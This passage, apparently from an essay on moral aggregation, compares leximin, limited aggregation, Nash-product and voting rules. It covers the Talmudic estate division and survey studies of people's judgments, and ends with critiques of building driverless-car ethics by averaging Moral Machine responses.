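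Even very mild protection for the worst off can lead to leximin in this way. Suppose that for every gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that the gain outweighs, no matter how many better-off people bear it. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only ranking of equal-sized populations that satisfies this condition along with replication invariance, the strong Pareto principle and indifference to who has which level of welfare. For example, suppose a gain of 1 for Gwen outweighs a loss of 0.01 for each better-off person. We can make 500 copies of her group and raise one poor person at a time from 1 to 2, with each of the better-off people losing 0.01 at every step. After 500 steps, the poor have 2 each and the others have fallen from 10 to 5. By replication invariance, (2, 5, 5, 5) is again better than (1, 10, 10, 10).

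Requiring that more poor people gain doesn't avoid egalitarian rules. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that, given replication invariance, a condition about many worst-off people is equivalent to one about a single person. *Population-Adjusted Egalitarianism* (2018) argues that a consistency requirement also leads to egalitarian rules if the best off should make a limited sacrifice for a large enough number of the worst off.

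### What it costs to avoid both tyrannies

One way out is to reject replication invariance. The *geometric Gini* ranking multiplies the best-off person's welfare by 1, the next person's by 2, the next by 4, and so on down to the worst off, and adds the results. The worst-off person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined (in a group of three, it is 4 against 3). A gain for her outweighs an equal loss for each of the others, but large enough gains for them can still outweigh a small loss for her. This ranking puts (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. Duplicating everyone reverses the order, putting (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66.

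Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling but see some sense in this reversal, because inequality harms more people in a larger population. Sakamoto's objection seems more serious. Under the geometric Gini, someone thirty places above the worst-off person has less than a billionth of the worst-off person's weight. Even if weights fell by only about 1 per cent from each person to the next, the welfare of almost everyone above the thousandth-worst-off would hardly matter.

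Sakamoto proposes measuring how many people gain as a share of the population. If a fixed number of people with large gains can always outweigh one person's small loss, we get a contradiction with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance. If we require a fixed proportion instead, the two are compatible. One ranking that satisfies both is

*V* = λ × (total of *u*ᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare),

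where *u*ᵢ is a person's welfare, θ is a poverty line and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the size of the population. Suppose λ is 0.2. Raising a poor person's welfare by 5, without lifting her above the line, adds at least 1 to *V*. If everyone above the line loses 1, *V* falls by at most 0.8, however many of them there are, because their losses enter only through the average.

This protection has limits. Sakamoto considers a large nation with a poverty line of 0. *V* is about 140 if one person has −100 and everyone else has 200, but about 80 if that person has 0 and everyone else has 100. The ranking therefore permits a great sacrifice by one person as long as the others gain enough. Sakamoto calls this verdict morbid and suggests capping the value of gains to people already well off, but such a cap would make large gains for them almost worthless.

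Another way out is to allow aggregation only among people below a certain level. We could minimise the total shortfall from a poverty line, giving more weight to larger shortfalls, and consider people above the line only to break ties. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this satisfies the remaining conditions, including replication invariance. But under this rule, giving a tiny benefit to one person just below the line would be an improvement even if everyone else fell from well above the line to exactly on it.

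We could also accept cycles. Suppose the person with the largest complaint decides between any two outcomes, and we measure complaints by differences in the square root of welfare, so the same gain counts for more if a person has less. This form of the strongest-claim rule satisfies all the other conditions, but it ranks (1, 1, 15) above (1, 0, 17), (1, 0, 17) above (0, 0, 25), and (0, 0, 25) above (1, 1, 15).

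The problem remains if we ask which acts are permissible instead of which outcomes are better. If the conditions apply whenever two options are both available, every option in the 500-person example is impermissible. Fleurbaey and colleagues can avoid this by applying priority for the worst off only when there are exactly two options, and by measuring each person's complaint against the best she could get from any available option. But as in Chapman's example, removing an option can then change which of the remaining ones we should choose. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable, since two of them think a permissible option must stay permissible when other options disappear and the third does not.

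### Which link to reject

Someone who accepts each step in Gwen's chain but rejects the policy could deny that "better" is transitive. That would do little to protect Hal, Ira and Joy, because a government that faced the three choices one at a time and followed the scheme each time would still end up with (2, 5, 5, 5).

Rejecting independence is more promising if some outcomes in the chain are unavailable. If the government can choose only between the first row and the last, it seems odd for its decision to depend on a case in which Hal loses 5 and Ira and Joy lose nothing. But anyone who adopts a two-person scheme as a general rule already has a verdict about that case, and would need to explain why that verdict is relevant only when the option is available.

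The two-person verdict is the weakest step in the argument. The policy seems unfair because Gwen gains 1 while the others lose 5 each, which is a unit comparison. If we can make that comparison for four people, we could also have made it when Gwen stood to gain one third and Hal to lose 5. If we can make only level comparisons, "one third" and "5" have no meaning, and we can't say that the others lose too much. So the objection to the conclusion depends on information that the scheme left out from the start.

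One can also reject the two-person verdict. Sen points out that reducing the inequality between two people is more clearly an improvement when they are the whole community than when it includes others, even if the others are unaffected. The first step brings Hal closer to Gwen but puts him 5 below Ira and Joy. Someone who cares about inequality across the whole group could therefore approve the change for a community of two and reject it for four. She would have to give up the two-person verdicts test, and could no longer use her scheme to decide what to do in larger groups.

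If the scheme favours the larger gain, people who reject the adding rule have the same choice. Suppose that in Scanlon's transmitter room, Jones has a claim of 1,000 for his hour of pain and each of 2,000 viewers has a claim of 1. We can divide the case into 2,000 steps, each of which lets one more viewer watch the match without interruption and gives Jones another 1.8 seconds of shocks. If all seconds of pain count equally, each step harms Jones by half a unit and benefits a viewer by 1, so the scheme approves it. After all the steps, Jones is left in pain until the match is over.

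Scanlon's defenders could say that the pain gets worse as it continues, so the later seconds count for more, but a larger audience would then restore the chain. A better reply is that nobody actually faces the choices in these steps. The rescuer has to justify a whole hour of pain to Jones, and a justification for each 1.8 seconds may not add up to a justification for the hour. This reply is plausible if morality is about what we can justify to each person, but it means giving up on deriving verdicts about large groups from verdicts about two people.

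### A case where the method works: dividing an estate

Verdicts about two people fit together much better when the problem is to divide something. The Talmud describes two people holding a garment, one claiming all of it and the other claiming half. The first receives three quarters and the second one quarter. A natural explanation is that the person who claims half concedes the other half, and the two split the disputed half equally.

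Each of two claimants first receives whatever the other does not claim, and they share the rest equally. Suppose they claim 100 and 200 from an amount of 125. The first claims only 100, so she concedes 25 to the second, who concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100 equally, so the first receives 50 and the second receives 75.

Another passage concerns a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to his three widows. If the estate is 100, they share it equally. If it is 300, they receive 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to their claims. But if it is 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. These numbers puzzled commentators for centuries. In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that all three divisions follow from the rule for the garment. For any two widows, that rule divides their combined share into the same amounts the passage gives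 them.

| Estate | Claims of 100, 200 and 300 receive | Claims of 100 and 200 | Claims of 100 and 300 | Claims of 200 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔ splits 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔ splits 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔ splits 33⅓, 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 125 splits 50, 75 | 125 splits 50, 75 | 150 splits 75, 75 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 150 splits 50, 100 | 200 splits 50, 150 | 250 splits 100, 150 |

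Aumann and Maschler also proved that for any number of claimants, exactly one division passes this check. To see why there can't be two, suppose two different divisions of the same estate, P and Q, both passed. Since the totals are equal, somebody (say Leah) would receive more under P than under Q, and somebody else (say Ruth) would receive less. Under the two-person rule, neither person's share falls when the amount they split grows. So if Leah and Ruth together receive at least as much under P as under Q, Ruth can't receive less under P, and if they together receive less, Leah can't receive more, which is a contradiction in either case.

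The division is also simple to find. If the estate is no more than half the total claims, everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half her claim. If the estate is larger, everyone falls short of her claim by the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half her claim.

Each pair of widows has its own amount to share, and the shares can change until every pair's division is correct. This isn't possible for an act that someone either does or doesn't do, because every pair has to accept the same answer. In example A, following the stronger preference gives "cycle" for the teacher and John, "cycle" for the teacher and Mary, and "drive" for John and Mary, so whatever the teacher does goes against the verdict for at least one pair.

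If the teacher met the students every week, the three of them could divide the weeks between cycling and driving. The problem would then be more like dividing an estate, except that money given to one widow can't go to another, whereas John and Mary both benefit whenever the teacher drives. A rule for dividing the weeks would still depend on whether two people who want the same thing should get more of it than one person would, and the rule for the garment doesn't cover that.

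## Comparing the rules with people's judgments

Someone who has chosen a rule can check its verdicts against people's judgments about particular cases. In 1990, a commission in the US state of Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by cost-effectiveness. It ranked tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. The ranking caused public outrage, and Oregon abandoned it. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, considers two explanations. The usual one is that the commission was right to add up benefits but gave too little extra weight to people with severe illnesses. Voorhoeve's is that many people deny that any number of capped teeth could outweigh a life.

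Surveys can help choose between these explanations because they can establish which verdicts people accept, though not which are correct. Most people might misjudge a case, and letting the majority decide would apply the counting rule to moral opinions. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give two reasons to care about public judgments anyway. Many philosophers test principles against the verdicts people hold confidently after reflection, and revise whichever seems less secure. Health authorities also act in the public's name, so their legitimacy depends partly on whether the public finds their principles reasonable.

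Participants in these studies usually judge conflicts between other people and have nothing at stake themselves. Their answers are moral preferences in Adler's sense, not the preferences of parties to the conflict.

### Adding benefits or multiplying them

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) told American adults that a local health department was considering three proposals, each with different effects on three groups, and asked them to choose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lower the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives. The study uses two formulas, where *u*ₐ(*c*) is the benefit of proposal *c* to group *a* and *b*ₐ is the size of the group:

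- *Utilitarian sum:* choose the proposal with the largest Σ *b*ₐ*u*ₐ(*c*).
- *Nash product:* choose the proposal with the largest Π *u*ₐ(*c*)^*b*ₐ, where Π means that we multiply the terms together.

The product comes from bargaining theory and is named after the mathematician John Nash. Moore and colleagues call it contractualist because they treat it as a way to find an option everyone could agree to. When the groups are equal in size, we can ignore *b*ₐ and add or multiply the benefits.

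In one case, three groups of 33 people would each save some number of dollars on a medical visit.

| | Apple | Bee | Cow | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal one was no better than proposal three for any group. The sum favours proposal two, while the product favours proposal three. Everyone has exactly $50 at stake between these two, so the counting rule and the adding rule both choose proposal two, by two groups to one. The strongest-claim rule gives a tie if the strength of a claim depends only on how much each person gains. To prefer proposal three, someone has to care about how little Apple would get under proposal two.

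Four sets of 102 participants saw the numbers alone or with different charts. The table gives the share of answers that matched each formula when the two formulas disagreed, and the share that matched both when they agreed. Guessing would produce a match 33 per cent of the time.

| Charts shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Shared choice, when the formulas agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
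| Areas | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volumes | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

In the area chart, the proposal with the largest area was the one with the highest sum, yet most people who saw that chart still picked the one with the highest product. So the charts did not simply push people towards the formula they depicted. They do seem to have helped people understand the problem, since without them fewer than half the answers were right even by both formulas' standards. Participants also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that maximised the smallest benefit, and to the one that scored highest on a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty.

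It is less clear that these people were thinking like contractualists. Multiplying benefits gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, and a logarithm rises more slowly as the benefit grows. A prioritarian who adds up benefits in this way would therefore give the same answers as someone looking for an agreement. Moore and colleagues doubt that participants were multiplying in their heads. The word "compromise" may also have affected the answers, because proposal two gives Apple almost nothing and so is a poor compromise even if it is the right thing to do.

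One advantage of the product over the sum is that it doesn't need a common unit for different people's welfare. With the welfare levels used earlier for example A, the product is 84 for driving (2 × 6 × 7) and 90 for cycling (6 × 3 × 5), so the teacher should cycle. Doubling all the teacher's numbers doubles both products and leaves the verdict unchanged. But the product depends on where each scale starts. Suppose every group had already saved $100 on each visit, and we counted that saving as well. Proposal two would then have a product of 4,080,501 and proposal three 3,442,951, so the verdict would reverse. The study always measured benefits from zero, so it doesn't show which starting point people would think fair.

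The two formulas also usually agree. They disagreed in about 17 per cent of randomly generated cases, and in under 1 per cent of those that used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The participants all lived in the United States. The main cases never varied the size of the groups, which matters a great deal for someone extending a two-person scheme.

### Choosing for a group from rankings alone

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, studied how people choose for a group when they know only its members' rankings. They had 405 students in Zurich choose how to divide five online tasks among five workers. The students saw each worker's ranking of the possible divisions, but symbols stood in for the divisions, so no student could favour a task she liked. One student in four was choosing for a real group, without knowing which of her decisions would count.

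In one of the 17 main cases, three workers rank the options C, B, A and two rank them A, B, C. Majority rule chooses C, and so does the Borda count, which gives C 6 points, B 5 and A 4. But if second place earns 1.4 points instead of 1, B wins by 7 to 6. More than 60 per cent of the students chose as if second place was worth more than half as much as first. They cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. Borda was also common, but very few students followed majority rule. The results were similar when Ambuehl and Bernheim asked samples of the general public in the United States and Sweden to allocate donations to charity.

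The students also seem to have treated rankings as clues to how strongly the workers held their preferences. When an option became unavailable but remained visible in the workers' rankings, the students' choices among the other options stayed much the same, but many changed when the researchers erased it from the rankings too. Arrow's independence condition forbids a rule to use this kind of clue, whereas Maskin's weaker condition allows it. The students' choices suggest that people shown rankings try to recover the information that rankings leave out, though this doesn't refute Arrow's condition.

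The rule that best fitted a student's choices about work also predicted her choices about donations to political parties, although there were small differences between the two settings. But different students followed different rules, so finding a single rule for the group would require first deciding how to combine their choices.

### How many small harms outweigh a death

Limited aggregation predicts that people will say no number of very small harms outweighs a death, but some number of serious harms does. Voorhoeve looked for this pattern in four earlier surveys.

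Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many cures of a lesser condition would equal the benefit of saving ten lives. About 40 per cent said that no number would be enough when the condition was a small cyst on the hand, but only 5 per cent said this when it was a benign brain tumour that caused debilitating headaches. The difference, 35.7 per cent, is the share whose answers fit limited aggregation, assuming that everyone who refused to trade lives for tumour cures also refused to trade them for cyst cures.

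In one survey, a representative US sample of 827 people chose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million of something less severe. Forty per cent would always cure the ten if the others had one paralysed foot, but only 7 per cent would if the others were paraplegic. Voorhoeve used a follow-up question about larger numbers to estimate that 19.5 per cent gave answers that fit limited aggregation. This is probably an underestimate, because a paralysed foot is still a serious harm. In another survey, of 83 Spanish students, a majority would save ten newborns rather than treat a very large number of people for moderate pain, but not rather than treat much worse conditions. The survey reported only the median answers, so we can't tell how many students held both views.

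The remaining survey, on the dilemma between the two tyrannies, asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether a large enough income gain for one poor person could justify taking £1 from every rich person, however many there were. Of these students, 33.0 per cent thought it could and also rejected leximin. On a different pair of questions, a majority rejected both tyrannies, so their rankings could be consistent only if they gave up one of the other conditions behind the dilemma. But £1 may make no difference to a rich person's welfare, and some students may have objected to taking people's money by force.

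Luptakova and Voorhoeve designed a new survey to avoid some of these problems. They recruited a representative sample of British adults and excluded those who didn't rank the three conditions in the intended order of severity, which left 389. Participants first chose between funding a programme that would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder and one that would cure 100 people of a less severe condition, either a mild nail disease or paraplegia. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

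| Can enough cases of nail disease outweigh the deaths? | Can enough cases of paraplegia? | Rule that fits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | adding, with or without extra weight for the worse off | 12% |
| no | yes | limited aggregation | 33% |
| no | no | leximin | 12% |
| other answers | | none of these | 44% |

The strongest-claim rule would produce the same answers as leximin here. Limited aggregation was the most popular view on the list, but two-thirds of the sample gave answers that didn't fit it. Privitera cites a further survey by Voorhoeve in which a substantial majority shared the intuitions behind limited aggregation.

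The largest group fitted no rule on the list, mainly because many people gave equal priority to 100 people with the fatal disorder and 100 with paraplegia, even after rating the disorder as clearly worse. The counting rule also gives this tie, but it would give one between the fatal disorder and the nail disease too, and only 6 per cent of answers did. Taurek's view may fit better, since it lets a rescuer help either group if it is permissible for someone to save herself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life. Other respondents may have been unwilling to choose.

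### How far to trust the answers

People's answers depend heavily on the question. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe earlier research in which the share of people who gave equal priority to conditions of different severity ranged from 12 to 43 per cent. It was lowest when people were reminded that the group they passed over would go untreated, and highest when they were asked which group would benefit more. People are also much more willing to say that no number of minor cures is enough when asked whom to treat than when asked which benefit is larger. That difference makes sense if, as Scanlon thinks, we may owe someone our help even when helping others would do more good in total.

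The same people can also endorse different rules from different standpoints. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance, where they might occupy any position, than they do as outside planners. Ambuehl and Bernheim note that people in veil experiments tend to make utilitarian choices. These choices give Harsanyi's impartial observer some support, but that support weakens when people judge from outside.

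Schokkaert and Tarroux also find that many people reject the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, one of the conditions behind the tyranny dilemma, and care a great deal about why incomes differ. None of the rules compared so far considers why one person has more than another. If people's answers reflect what they think someone deserves, they are poor evidence for or against a rule that considers only welfare.

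Even a stable and popular judgment needs an explanation before it can support a rule. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may feel hardly any difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. If large numbers similarly leave us unmoved, our refusal to let a million small harms outweigh a death may be a failure of imagination. Voorhoeve thinks this is plausible at first sight but lacks evidence. He proposes instead that people sympathise with, and respect, the person who has far more to lose than anyone else. The first explanation would undermine the case for limited aggregation and the second would strengthen it, but the surveys so far don't show which is correct.

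### Turning people's judgments into a rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further by building a rule from people's judgments. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an accident involving a driverless car. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill a pedestrian crossing on a red light. The data contained about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, an average of 14 each. The system has four steps.

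1. Collect each person's comparisons of two outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences, with weights for features such as the number of victims and their ages.
3. Combine these into one model by averaging the weights.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their model, most common voting rules, including plurality and Borda, accept the outcome with the highest score. The choice of voting rule mattered a lot in example B but hardly matters here, because the averaging in step 3 has already combined people's moral opinions. That averaging amounts to applying the adding rule to those opinions.

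Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, summarises an analysis of how averaging people's weights affects a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of people give a weight of +1 to saving the younger victim and 30 per cent give it −1. The average is +0.4, so the car always saves the younger victim. If the two groups disagree less sharply, the minority wins some of the disputed decisions, but still less than 30 per cent of them. The majority can sometimes do better by exaggerating its views to cancel out the minority's. Picking one person's model at random for each decision would give the minority its 30 per cent, but Feffer suspects people would not want to be subject to a stranger's opinion.

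How serious this objection is depends on what the judgments are for. The website's visitors were judging what should happen to strangers, so the minority in Feffer's analysis loses influence over what happens to other people, not to its own members. If the visitors' answers are evidence about what the car should do, no group is entitled to a fixed share of the decisions. But if the system is a way for citizens to share control over cars on public roads, a group that always loses has a reasonable complaint. Either way, nobody asks the people in the accident what they want or how much they have to lose.

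In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining opinions in this way can't replace moral argument about which rule is right. Someone still has to decide whose opinions to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each of these is a moral decision.
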